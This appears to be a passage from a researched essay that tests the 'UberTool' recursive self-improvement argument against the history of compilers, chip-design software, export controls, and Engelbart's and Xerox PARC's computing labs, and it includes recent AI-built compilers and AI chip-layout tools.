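People use CompilerTwo to write CompilerThree. This larger loop could in principle be much stronger, because it includes everything that programmers learn.

Self-compilation has helped make simple compilers far easier to write. An IBM team under John Backus began work on FORTRAN, the first widely used high-level language, in 1954. The team kept expecting to finish in about six months, and delivered the compiler in April 1957 after some 18 person-years of work. Much of this went into optimisation, since Backus thought programmers would reject a compiler whose output ran much more slowly than hand-written machine code. By the 1980s, students could write a respectable compiler in a one-term course. Earlier compilers helped by letting the students work in a high-level language, as did the mathematical theory of grammars and programs that write part of a compiler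 automatically. Meanwhile, the best compilers came to require more work. GCC and LLVM, its main open-source competitor, each contain millions of lines of code and have had hundreds of contributors.

The speed of compiled programs is easier to measure. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a joke counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Proebsting's law is that compiler advances double the speed of programs every 18 years. He reasoned that optimisation makes a typical program about four times as fast and that researchers had been working on it for about 36 years. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so each took about 18 years, which is a gain of about 4% a year.

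Scott tested this by running a standard set of programs on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with optimisation switched off and comparing the results with the manufacturer's best published ones. Programs that worked mainly with whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast with optimisation, on average. Scientific programs, which use numbers with decimal places, averaged 8.1 times as fast, with ratios ranging from 3.5 to more than 17. Dating the research from 1955, Scott estimated the improvement at about 2.8% a year for the whole-number programs and 4.9% for the scientific ones. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year.

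As Scott acknowledged, compilers no longer produce truly naive code even with optimisation off, which is a problem for the test. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) calls comparing optimised with unoptimised code an "obvious but wrong" way to track progress over time. The better experiment is to compile the same program with old and new compilers and run both versions on the same machine. The paper predicted that even 4% a year would prove too high.

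Two small experiments of this kind found different rates of improvement. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) compared LLVM versions from 2010 and 2020 on a graphics library. Code from the newer version mostly ran 10–20% faster, a gain of only 1–2% a year, but the library's author had already tuned it carefully by hand, which may have left the compiler less to improve. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found that nine years of work on GCC cut the running time of an artificial test program by about 27% at a high optimisation setting. This is equivalent to a speedup of about 3.6% a year, close to Proebsting's figure.

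Both experiments found that compilers became slower, even though a better compiler should make the next one run faster. LLVM took more than twice as long to produce optimised code in 2020 as in 2010, and GCC's compilation time rose by about 42% over the nine years. Compilers did gain the speed that Yudkowsky's example feeds back into the search, but their developers kept adding optimisations that took more time to run than better compilation could save, for improvements of a few per cent a year.

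A newcomer can also get most of the benefit with a small part of the work. CompCert is a research compiler whose designers prioritised a mathematical proof that it translates programs correctly. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that, on a small test suite, CompCert's output ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised GCC output and only 12% slower than GCC's at the usual optimisation setting. If hardware was improving by 60% a year, as Scott claimed, about three months of hardware progress would make up that 12%.

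### How rivals got their compilers

The three-stage bootstrap makes UberTool's plan hard to carry out with a compiler. A rival who obtains the source code can start from any compiler good enough to translate it, and after two rounds will have exactly the same program as the leader. None of the advantage the leader has built up over the years is unique to its compiled copy, so a compiler maker has to keep the source code secret or lose the whole advantage at once. For much of the history of compilers, makers gave the source code away or the law pushed them towards doing so.

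IBM supplied FORTRAN to help sell computers, and other manufacturers soon wrote their own versions. By 1963 there were more than 40 FORTRAN compilers. Pascal spread more directly, through bootstrapping. In the 1970s Niklaus Wirth's group in Zurich, which had created the language, sent out a kit containing a Pascal compiler in two forms, as Pascal source code and as code for a very simple imaginary computer. The recipient wrote a short program that imitated this computer and ran the compiler on it. The recipient then changed the source code so that the compiler would produce machine code for a real computer, and compiled the new version with the slow one running on the imitated computer.

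C spread partly because of an antitrust settlement. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, signed a consent decree in 1956 that largely confined it to communications and required it to license its patents. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing the Unix operating system at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in 1969. Ritchie designed C in the early 1970s, and the two rewrote most of Unix in it. AT&T's lawyers thought the decree prevented the company from selling Unix as an ordinary product, so it licensed the system to universities for a small fee, with the source code of the C compiler included. Businesses paid more. The break-up of the telephone system in 1984 freed AT&T to sell computers and software, but by then a generation of students had learned C and competitors were selling their own versions of Unix. We can't infer from this what AT&T would have done with C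 without the decree.

Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU project to write a free alternative to Unix, used copyright law to keep GCC open. Anyone may use and change GCC, but anyone who distributes a changed version must provide its source code on the same terms. NeXT, Steve Jobs's computer company, wanted to add support for the language Objective-C and keep that part secret. Stallman objected that the licence did not allow this, and NeXT released the code. Without the licence, NeXT could have gained an advantage with little work by building on GCC and keeping its improvement private.

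LLVM's licence does permit that. Chris Lattner began the project at the University of Illinois in 2000. Apple hired him in 2005 and paid for much of the development of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and related languages. Google, Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia have also contributed engineers' time, although several of them are competitors. The licence lets them keep their changes private, and some do. But a firm that does so has to adapt those changes to each new public version, which gives it a reason to contribute any that aren't worth the work of keeping private.

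### Did secrecy pay?

Proprietary compilers are the closest example here of tools that a firm kept to itself. Their makers could sell a compiler as machine code and keep its source code secret, since source code is very hard to reconstruct from machine code. If secrecy were enough to build a lasting lead, some proprietary compiler should have pulled steadily ahead of the free ones.

Some compiler makers did have an advantage in quality. In the *Collective Mind* experiments, an eight-year-old compiler from PathScale, a small commercial supplier, produced faster code for one program than the latest versions of GCC and LLVM. But PathScale had built on a compiler that Silicon Graphics had released as open source, and being ahead did not make it a large company. A compiler that makes a customer's programs somewhat faster does little to help its maker write the next one.

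Intel had more to gain, since its compiler could make its chips look better. Programs built with it checked for an Intel processor and often used slower code on processors from AMD, Intel's main competitor. In a 2010 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Intel agreed to tell customers that its compiler might not optimise equally for other makers' chips. Secrecy probably helped Intel in this case, but the benefit depended on its position in the chip market.

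Intel nevertheless moved its C and C++ compilers to LLVM, finishing in 2021. IBM, Arm and the supercomputer maker Cray also rebuilt their C compilers on LLVM or Clang. All four had their own engineers and proprietary code, but decided that the shared base was a better starting point. Microsoft, the main exception, still develops its own C++ compiler, which it can fund with income from the rest of its business.

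Firms could make money from a proprietary compiler. Borland did well from 1983 by selling Turbo Pascal, a fast compiler, for $49.95, when competing products cost several times as much. But it made that money by selling to as many programmers as possible, including people who wrote competing software, whereas UberTool would have kept the compiler in-house.

### Compilers written by AI

In all these cases people had to write the new source code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment in giving that job to AI. Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. Each copy picked a task, marked it as taken, merged its changes with everyone else's and started on another. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, they had produced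 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

People still shaped the work. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests that would show the agents whether they were making progress. When they reached Linux, all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini then used GCC, an open compiler that other people had spent decades improving, as the reference. GCC compiled most of Linux, and the new compiler compiled a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

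Even with every optimisation switched on, the new compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all of its optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and near the end of the project new features kept breaking old ones. Lattner reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. Claude had no internet access during the project, but models like it are trained on large amounts of published code, so the achievement may owe a good deal to earlier open-source compilers.

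These limits applied to one model in February 2026, and they were changing quickly. Carlini had given the same task to earlier models in the series. The earliest could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5, the version just before, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

Other researchers have used language models to improve the output of existing compilers. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) lists methods that made programs 3.01%, 7.3% and 8.46% smaller than LLVM's strongest size-reducing setting did. The experiments used different programs and versions of LLVM, so the figures don't form a trend. Gains of this size are about what one would expect in a field where human experts have already found most of the easy improvements.

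Carlini's agents could improve a C compiler by rewriting its source code, which Chiang's CompilerTwo could not do. One agent's job was to make the new compiler faster, and another's was to make its output more efficient. But a better C compiler does very little to make a better Claude. Anthropic published the compiler's source code but kept the model that wrote it on its own servers.

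## How are chips used to design chips, and who profits?

A programmer can use a better compiler within an hour or so of finishing it. Engineers have to wait much longer to use a better chip to design its successor, because a factory has to make it first. Even so, they have been designing chips on computers for half a century, and nobody could now lay out a processor with billions of transistors by hand.

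### From a description to a factory

Engineers first describe what the chip should do on each tick of its clock, in a language such as Verilog. One line might specify that on the next tick, register C will hold the sum of registers A and B. A program called a logic synthesiser turns this text into gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT. Many arrangements of gates can add two numbers, and they differ in size and speed. The synthesiser searches for one that is fast enough and small enough. On a faster computer, it can search further or work on a larger piece of the chip at once.

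Another program then chooses a position for every gate (placement) and connects them through a stack of metal layers (routing). Short wires save time and power, but gates packed too closely leave no room for the wires. Ten gates can fill ten slots in about 3.6 million ways, and a large chip has many millions of gates. No computer can try every arrangement, so the programs use rules of thumb to find a good one. Here too, more computing power allows more attempts, though each further attempt tends to improve the result less.

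Checking a design uses the most computing power. A mistake that reaches the factory can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months, so engineers simulate the chip first. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock ticks a second needs about 35 days to simulate one second of a 3 GHz processor. To save time, engineers also use emulators, which are cabinets of special chips configured to behave like the new design. At a million ticks a second, an emulator does the same job in under an hour. Emulation is the most direct way of using chips to design chips, because existing chips do the work of the new one before it is made.

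None of these programs predicts the voltages and currents inside a circuit. Engineers use circuit simulators for that. The best known is SPICE, which Laurence Nagel and others wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. They could use 256 kilobytes of memory on the university's mainframe during the day and 384 at night. Nagel (1996) recalled in *The Life of SPICE* that it could handle about 25 transistors at best, while simulators 25 years later could handle circuits a thousand times larger. Better computers helped a great deal, but chips had grown even faster. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium Pro had 5.5 million in 1995, about 2,400 times as many.

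Much of the improvement in simulation also came from mathematics. Most points in a circuit connect directly to only a few others, so the table of coefficients in the circuit's equations is mostly zeros. Nagel's group wrote a solver that skipped the zeros, and Nagel credits it with making it possible to simulate circuits orders of magnitude larger than earlier programs could handle.

After the checks, the designers send a file of shapes to a factory. Fabrication is mostly outside the loop. Design software can make better use of transistors, but making them smaller takes better optics, chemistry and equipment, from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML. Computers help a little with fabrication. Light blurs as it passes through the patterned masks used to print a chip, so engineers calculate distorted patterns that will print correctly. In 2023 Nvidia announced software that did this calculation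 about 40 times faster on its graphics chips. But the wafers still have to go through hundreds of physical steps.

This makes the loop slow as well as long. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI did all the research, estimates a delay of many months for new chip technology, because factories have to adopt it and then produce a stock of chips. Building new factories takes years. Forethought also expects this loop to spread power among the owners of AI, chips and the supply chain, in countries including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An UberTool that owned only the design software would own just one part of that chain.

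### How outsiders learned to design chips

SPICE began as coursework. Ron Rohrer, who taught circuit simulation at Berkeley, told the class that everyone would pass if a colleague, Donald Pederson, approved of the program they wrote. Pederson approved, and Nagel developed the program further. Berkeley put SPICE in the public domain from the beginning, which Nagel thinks is the biggest reason it spread. Students learned it at university, took jobs at chip companies and wrote to Berkeley for a copy. Other firms sold improved versions. SHMJ, a Japanese museum of semiconductor history, lists HSPICE and PSPICE among the commercial programs based on the published code. By 1996, such simulators were a business worth several hundred million dollars a year.

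A designer also had to know what a factory could make. Each factory had its own long list of rules on how wide wires had to be and how far apart. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto replaced these lists with a short set of rules written in multiples of one length, λ (lambda). A metal wire, for instance, had to be at least 3λ wide, which was 6 microns if λ was 2 microns. When a factory improved until λ was 1 micron, the same drawing worked at half the size. The rules wasted some space, since the real limits did not all shrink together, but a student could learn them in a few weeks.

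Good Science Project's *MOSIS* explains that people had previously learned chip design techniques by consulting for a chip manufacturer. Conway taught a new design method at MIT in 1978. In the spring of 1980, 250 designers from 15 universities and research organisations submitted 171 projects, and Hewlett-Packard made the chips.

Making one experimental chip was still expensive, because a factory processes a whole wafer at a time. From 1981, MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California, combined many customers' designs on one wafer, so that each customer paid only for the area they used. According to All About Circuits, this meant a research group could afford a job that had cost tens of thousands of dollars. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the service. MOSIS handled 1,706 designs in the twelve months to June 1985, according to its present-day successor, MOSIS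 2.0, and 12,201 over the decade, according to a DARPA report cited in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025).

Some of these designs led to new companies. James Clark, an early user of the shared wafers, designed a graphics chip at Stanford and founded Silicon Graphics to sell computers built around it. The US government had thus paid for the training, software and first chips of potential competitors to the established chip firms.

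### From in-house tools to three vendors

In the 1970s, large manufacturers such as IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments wrote most of their own design software. These tools were captive, meaning competitors could not buy them. If UberTool's plan could work anywhere in the chip industry, it should have worked for these firms, because they made the chips, the computers and the software that linked the two.

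Instead, specialist companies took over most of the work. Daisy, Valid and Mentor Graphics started selling design systems around 1981. In 1986, as General Electric was getting out of chips, a group led by Aart de Geus left with its logic-synthesis technology and founded Synopsys with GE's backing. Cadence was formed by a merger in 1988, and Siemens bought Mentor in 2017. Robert Brayton, whose LISP compiler had lost out to Hart and Levin's, became a leading researcher in logic synthesis at IBM and then at Berkeley, which gave away its synthesis programs too.

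A specialist software company can spread the cost of a program over hundreds of customers, while a chipmaker's in-house group has only one. The specialist also sees more kinds of design, so it encounters more bugs. Once contract factories such as TSMC began supplying the technical files for each new process in the formats of the main commercial tools, a firm that used its own software had to redo that work itself.

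Intel held out longer than most, and its factories were so closely matched to its own tools that outsiders found the factories hard to use. This became a handicap when Intel wanted to make chips for other companies. In July 2026 Cadence signed an agreement with Intel that its executives called a historic shift in the relationship (Chen, 2026, *Cadence raises 2026 outlook after record quarter, flags major Intel deal*).

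This resembles Rosenberg's machine-tool story, in which manufacturers first built their own machines and then bought them from specialists. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, argues that Rosenberg's account works well for the parts of the computer industry that sell mainly to technologists, but badly for the commercial applications where most of the value has arisen. When the customers are technologists, what suppliers learn forms a common pool, as it did among toolmakers. Design software fits this account because chip designers are technologists. However, Rosenberg's toolmakers numbered in the hundreds, while just three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, held about 74% of the design-software market in 2024, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

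### How much did the tools save?

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that the chip industry used to publish, estimated how much advances in design technology had reduced the cost of designing chips. Its *2001 Design* (2001) put the design cost of a typical chip for a handheld computer at about $15 million, and at $342 million without the advances made since 1993. Ten years later, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) put the hardware design cost of a larger chip for portable devices at $25.7 million, and at about $7.7 billion without the advances.

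The method was simple. The roadmap's authors asked the research firm Gartner/Dataquest to estimate how many gates one designer could complete in a year. The answer was 4,000 in 1990 and, after a series of advances, 1,200,000 by 2011. They then calculated

design cost = (gates in the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer and tools.

The 2011 chip had 48.9 million gates, so it needed about 41 designer-years. Its $25.7 million cost works out to roughly $630,000 per designer-year, including software. At 1990 productivity, the same chip would have needed more than 12,000 designer-years, or $7.7 billion at the same rate. The 300-fold saving is therefore just the estimated 300-fold rise in productivity, expressed in dollars. Nobody actually saved $7.7 billion, since without the advances nobody would have tried to design such a chip.

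The productivity estimate is uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated 1999 output at 360,000 gates per designer for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, about 6 and 12 times Gartner's figure for that year.

The source of the 300-fold gain is a more serious problem for the idea of a strong loop. ITRS lists each advance with the productivity reached after it, and multiplying together the gains from each type of advance gives the following.

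| Type of advance, 1990–2011 | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Reusing ready-made blocks of circuitry | 18.5 |
| Better design and checking software | 5.0 |
| Repeating many identical processor cores | 2.0 |
| Engineers who take a block through every step | 1.6 |

The biggest gain came from reusing existing design blocks for most of the chip. Reuse needs software to connect and check the blocks, so its gains can't be separated cleanly from those of software, but the advances that were mainly better software multiplied productivity by only about five over 21 years, or 8% a year. Faster chips can account for only part of that growth, because it also includes the gains from better methods that programmers invented. Over the same period, transistor counts followed Moore's law, growing about 41% a year, and the roadmap repeatedly warned that designers could not keep up.

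The feedback loop from chips to chip design was probably essential but weak. Without computers, chip design would have stopped at a few thousand transistors. But a 10% faster chip did not make its designers nearly 10% better at producing the next one.

### Small revenue from an essential tool

Chip companies cannot work without design software, and three vendors supply most of it, yet the design-tool industry's revenue is small compared with chip sales. The industry's revenue was $5.71 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026). Chip sales that quarter were $403.3 billion, according to tEDmag's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 35.1% in Q2 2026* (2026), so the tool industry's revenue was 1.4% of its customers' sales.

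Even that figure overstates software revenue, because the $5.71 billion includes $2.2 billion for ready-made circuit designs, which firms such as Arm license to chip companies, and $252 million for services. The remaining $3.26 billion, for software, is about 0.8% of chip sales.

The share was higher a year earlier, at 2.7% for 2025. Electronic system design revenue that year was $21.2 billion, the sum of quarterly figures from SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026), SEMI's releases of January and April 2026, and EconoTimes, which is the source for the second quarter. The total for chip sales is from I-Connect007's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*.

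The ratio of design-tool sales to chip sales halved because chip sales surged while tool sales grew at their usual pace. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) found that memory sales in the first half of the year were up 305% on the year before, driven by demand from AI data centres. Total chip sales kept climbing in the third quarter, to $517.7 billion (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). Tool vendors mostly charge for using their software for a set period, so a memory maker that sells the same chip for three times the price needs no extra licences. The vendors gain nothing from the boom until their customers start more designs.

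A vendor can earn more by selling its best design tool than by keeping it to design its own chips. Suppose a new program cuts a fifth off the cost of a $25.7 million design, saving about $5 million. A vendor that used it only for one chip of its own would save that amount once. If it sold the program to 200 design teams at $1 million each, it would collect $200 million, and the customers would still be better off. To earn more by keeping the program, the vendor would need a huge chip business. Cheaper design would not be enough to build one, because the vendor would also need a good architecture, customers, programmers who write for the chip, and factory capacity.

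A vendor that competed with chip firms would probably also lose its existing business. Chip firms show vendors their unfinished designs when they need help, and they would not show them to a competitor. Vendors do come fairly close to designing chips, but they still sell what they design. Synopsys and Cadence license circuit blocks to their customers, and Cadence sells emulators containing processors it designs.

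### AI as a chip designer

Google had less reason to share, because it designs AI chips, called TPUs, mainly for its own data centres. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*, describing a system later named AlphaChip. AlphaChip positions macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then places the small gates. The system scores the layout by estimated wire length, crowding of wires and density, and adjusts the network to improve the next score. Engineers can train the network on older chip blocks before using it on a new one. The paper reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

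Other researchers could not confirm this. Satrajit Chatterjee, then at Google, led an internal study that found older methods did at least as well. Google declined to publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in 2022, and a lawsuit followed. In 2023 Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who had praised the paper in *Nature* when it appeared, and his colleagues published tests of Google's method on public designs. A Cadence program generally beat it. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help, also beat it in most cases.

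Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the practice on older blocks, which was the main point of the method, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* put a warning on the paper while it investigated, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip in every TPU generation since the original paper, and reports that in three recent generations the wires were roughly 3% to 6% shorter than in its experts' layouts.

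Google probably wouldn't keep using AlphaChip if it made its chips worse, but that doesn't show that AlphaChip beats commercial tools. Outsiders can't repeat the test on TPU blocks because those designs are secret. Even if Google's figures are right, shorter wires in some blocks improve a finished TPU by much less than 6%, and a slightly better TPU improves the next AlphaChip by even less. Google also released the code, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design for other firms, much as Maudslay's best men left to start their own workshops.

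The vendors had moved into AI before the dispute began. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020. The company's ordinary tools have many settings, and DSO.ai tries combinations of them, runs the design through the tools each time, and learns which combinations work. By early 2023, customers had used it on 100 designs that they sent to manufacturing. DSO.ai fits the idea of a loop better than most AI tools do, because it turns additional computing power directly into better designs. But it resembles the compiler-tuning experiments and probably has the same diminishing returns.

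In 2025 Google DeepMind described a more flexible system, AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests determine which to keep. It rewrote part of a heavily optimised TPU arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Engineers checked that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve helped with describing the chip, a stage where people had previously made nearly all the decisions, but the published example was one small simplification.

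Designers seem to find such tools useful, judging by sales. Chen reports that Cadence raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 19%, citing broad demand for its AI-driven tools. But we can't infer much from sales about how much faster customers finish a chip. The vendors' own staffing figures are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes reports that they had 71,396 employees in the second quarter of 2026, down 1.6% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 12.2%. AI that writes design software could produce that pattern, but SEMI reported that headcount was up 12.6% one quarter earlier, so it is too early to call it a trend.

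Nvidia has as much reason as anyone to want better design tools for itself, and it had the money to buy them outright. Instead, in December 2025 it invested $2 billion in Synopsys as part of a non-exclusive partnership to help move design software onto Nvidia's graphics chips. Nvidia gains if Synopsys's other customers, including Nvidia's competitors, buy its chips to run the software.

### Export controls

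A country can still have an advantage when chip-design tools are sold to every firm. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens runs its design-software business from the United States, so the US government can decide who else gets the tools.

The US government used this power narrowly at first. In August 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers were only just starting to use in their most advanced chips. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Chinese firms could still buy tools for designing chips with older kinds of transistors. Individual companies faced tighter limits. Huawei had lost access to American design software in 2019, and in December 2024 the department put Empyrean, China's largest design-software company, on its list of restricted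 firms.

In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the department told all three vendors that they needed a licence to sell design software to China. Synopsys stopped its sales there and withdrew its financial forecast. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. In early July, the government lifted the restriction as part of a deal in which China eased its own limits on rare earth exports. The 2022 rule stayed in force. The restriction was too brief to show how a lasting ban would affect Chinese designers, but it showed that the United States could impose one quickly and that China could use rare earth exports to press for its removal.

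People evade export controls on software, as they evaded Britain's old ban on exporting machinery. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was already under US restrictions. But design software goes out of date, unlike a smuggled spinning machine, which kept working for years. Each new manufacturing process needs new technical files and often a new version of the program, so a firm that loses contact with its vendor can keep designing for old processes but falls behind on new ones.

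China's vendors are still small. Empyrean's revenue in 2024 was about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million, compared with more than $6 billion for Synopsys. Empyrean's tools are strongest for display panels and analogue circuits, and cover less of the work on large digital chips. Huawei announced in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, a generation the leading manufacturers reached in about 2014. By then Huawei had been without American tools for four years. Later that year it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor of its own design, made in China, so losing current American software had slowed Huawei down but not stopped it.

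## Why did the pioneers of interactive computing not pull ahead?

Toolmakers, compiler writers and chip firms have mostly improved their own tools while making something else. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), made that improvement his goal, so he became the main test case in the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world.

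### A plan for tools that make tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that a lack of intelligence seldom stops people from solving hard problems. People think with the help of equipment, language, methods and training, and Engelbart wanted engineers to redesign all four together around the computer. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others, and saw no reason why the gains should be smaller than those in travel since horses and sailing ships.

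Engelbart planned to begin with four to six programmers, who would build tools to make themselves better at programming, specifically "the kind that you find you have to do in your research". He gave nine reasons for starting with programmers. One was that a program either works or doesn't, so improvement would be easy to see. The last was that research on computer tools involves a lot of programming, so better programming tools would speed up that research. The team was to build rough tools quickly, then use them to tackle the slower and harder improvements.

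If this went well, Engelbart would divide the work between two groups. One would build tools for the researchers, itself included, and the other would turn the results into systems for people outside the laboratory. He thought that by then the hardest problem might be getting people to adopt those systems. He later reduced the scheme to three levels, A, B and C. In a hospital, A would be treating patients, B would be improving how the staff treat them, and C would be getting better at making such improvements. Engelbart meant to share whatever came out of level C, whereas UberTool would have kept it to itself.

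### What the laboratory built

DARPA, then called ARPA, began funding Engelbart's laboratory in 1963. Five years and three computers later, *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described the fourth version of the laboratory's system, NLS. Twelve workstations shared one computer. Good displays were expensive, so the laboratory drew each user's picture on a small screen in the machine room, pointed a television camera at it and sent the image to a monitor in the user's office. This cost about $5,500 per workstation.

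A user kept one hand on a mouse, which the laboratory had invented, and the other on a set of five keys, pressed in combinations like chords on a piano. To delete a word, the user entered D and W, pointed at the word and confirmed. In the laboratory's own tests, the mouse was faster and more accurate than a light pen or a joystick. Documents were outlines of numbered statements with links between them. A reader could follow a link, or show only the top few levels of a long document or the first line of each statement.

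The researchers used NLS to write their plans, reports and programs, including NLS itself. They kept a description of its commands as an outline inside the system. To change a command, they edited the description, and a translator program turned it into a new version of NLS, which they used to make the next change. They also had a program for producing translators, so they could improve the language they used to describe commands. This is a stronger loop than a compiler compiling itself, because people were inventing something new on each round.

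On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, most of whom worked with punched cards or printing terminals. In an hour and a half, they saw the mouse, linked documents, on-screen editing and a shared screen with live video of a colleague in Menlo Park. Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, remembers being "completely blown away". He approached the engineer in charge, Bill English, offered to help, and went to work at the laboratory.

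### The laboratory comes apart

*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) puts Engelbart's staff at about 30 by 1969, and the Computer History Museum gives a peak of 50. By 1969 Engelbart was looking for the next group of users. In 1967 he had volunteered to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a decision his staff did not welcome. He hoped that people elsewhere would come for the documents and then keep using NLS.

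Few of the network's users wanted NLS. At most they wanted a reference library, and they preferred simpler electronic mail programs with fewer features. NLS had its own mail system and a permanent archive of messages and documents. The archive gained more than 30,000 entries in five years, but neither it nor the mail system caught on outside the laboratory. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of its managers, wrote that the information centre often had to perceive the network's needs "in NLS terms" and so sometimes failed to recognise them.

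A team that tests tools on itself can stop noticing what a newcomer would find hard, because its members learn the system as they build it. For example, Engelbart and English thought five hours of practice was enough to make the five-key set worthwhile, but that is much more to ask of a casual user than of a researcher. Engelbart's 1962 report described a user entering 180 words a minute with such keys, with the help of many abbreviations. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, says that the real keys anecdotally reached about 50, and asks why Engelbart never switched to the stenographer's keyboard, whose operators regularly exceed 180. Engelbart kept using the five keys into the 1980s.

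In 1970 and 1971 several veterans, including English, left for Xerox's new research centre nearby. In 1972 Engelbart put the remaining staff into compulsory weekly discussion groups. They complained that roles and goals were unclear and that Engelbart developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. Some also attended est, a confrontational self-help course. The course probably explains little, since Bardini and Friedewald take much of the est story from a lightly fictionalised memoir, and some of Xerox's best researchers took the same course without obvious harm to their work. The complaints about goals are better documented, because the staff filed them in NLS.

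Relations with ARPA were also poor. Watson reported in 1972 that people at a network meeting regarded the laboratory as something of a joke. ARPA's funding ended in the mid-1970s after twelve years. In 1977 SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and Engelbart moved to Tymshare with it.

### Xerox has a turn

Xerox founded its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 because its managers wanted to sell more than copiers. PARC was in some ways a better candidate for UberTool than Engelbart's laboratory, because it had a rich parent company and designed its own computers. Robert Taylor, who had backed Engelbart at ARPA, recruited many of PARC's computer scientists.

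PARC's researchers kept the mouse but replaced the shared computer with the Alto, a single-user machine they had from 1973. Its screen could show a page as it would look in print. They linked Altos through Ethernet, a local network they had invented, and printed on the first laser printers. They also made the software easier to learn by replacing many of the coded commands with menus and windows. They wrote new programs for the Alto on Altos, so PARC too was using its tools to build better ones.

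Xerox also had a long lead. The first comparable machine at a price most people would consider was Apple's Macintosh, released in 1984, eleven years after the Alto. If the gains from better tools for making tools compound quickly, eleven years should have been enough for Xerox to pull ahead. But Xerox didn't release its commercial version, the Star, until 1981, at about $16,600 per workstation. IBM's first personal computer, released the same year, was much cruder, but it started at $1,565 and sold far better.

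PARC's ideas spread mainly through people who left. Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of Ethernet, founded 3Com in 1979 to sell networking equipment. John Warnock and Charles Geschke had designed a language for describing pages to printers. Xerox was slow to release it, so they left, founded Adobe in 1982 and wrote a new one. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on the Alto's word processor, joined Microsoft in 1981 and led the development of Word. Apple's engineers saw the Alto's software in 1979, after Apple let Xerox buy some of its shares, and several PARC researchers later moved to Apple. Apple still had a lot of work to do. PARC's mouse reportedly cost about $300, and Apple's designers cut that to around a tenth by using a loose rubber ball and a plastic case.

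The business scholar Henry Chesbrough counted 35 organisations that emerged from Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002), he disputes the popular story that Xerox simply "fumbled the future". Xerox let people leave as they pleased for some years, then set up a venture-capital arm, and eventually kept the new companies that fitted its strategy and released the rest. Chesbrough still thinks Xerox gave up potential value by doing this. In the early 2000s, the spin-offs that had gone public were together worth more than Xerox, although Xerox's shares had recently collapsed. The count excludes Apple and Microsoft, which were not spin-offs.

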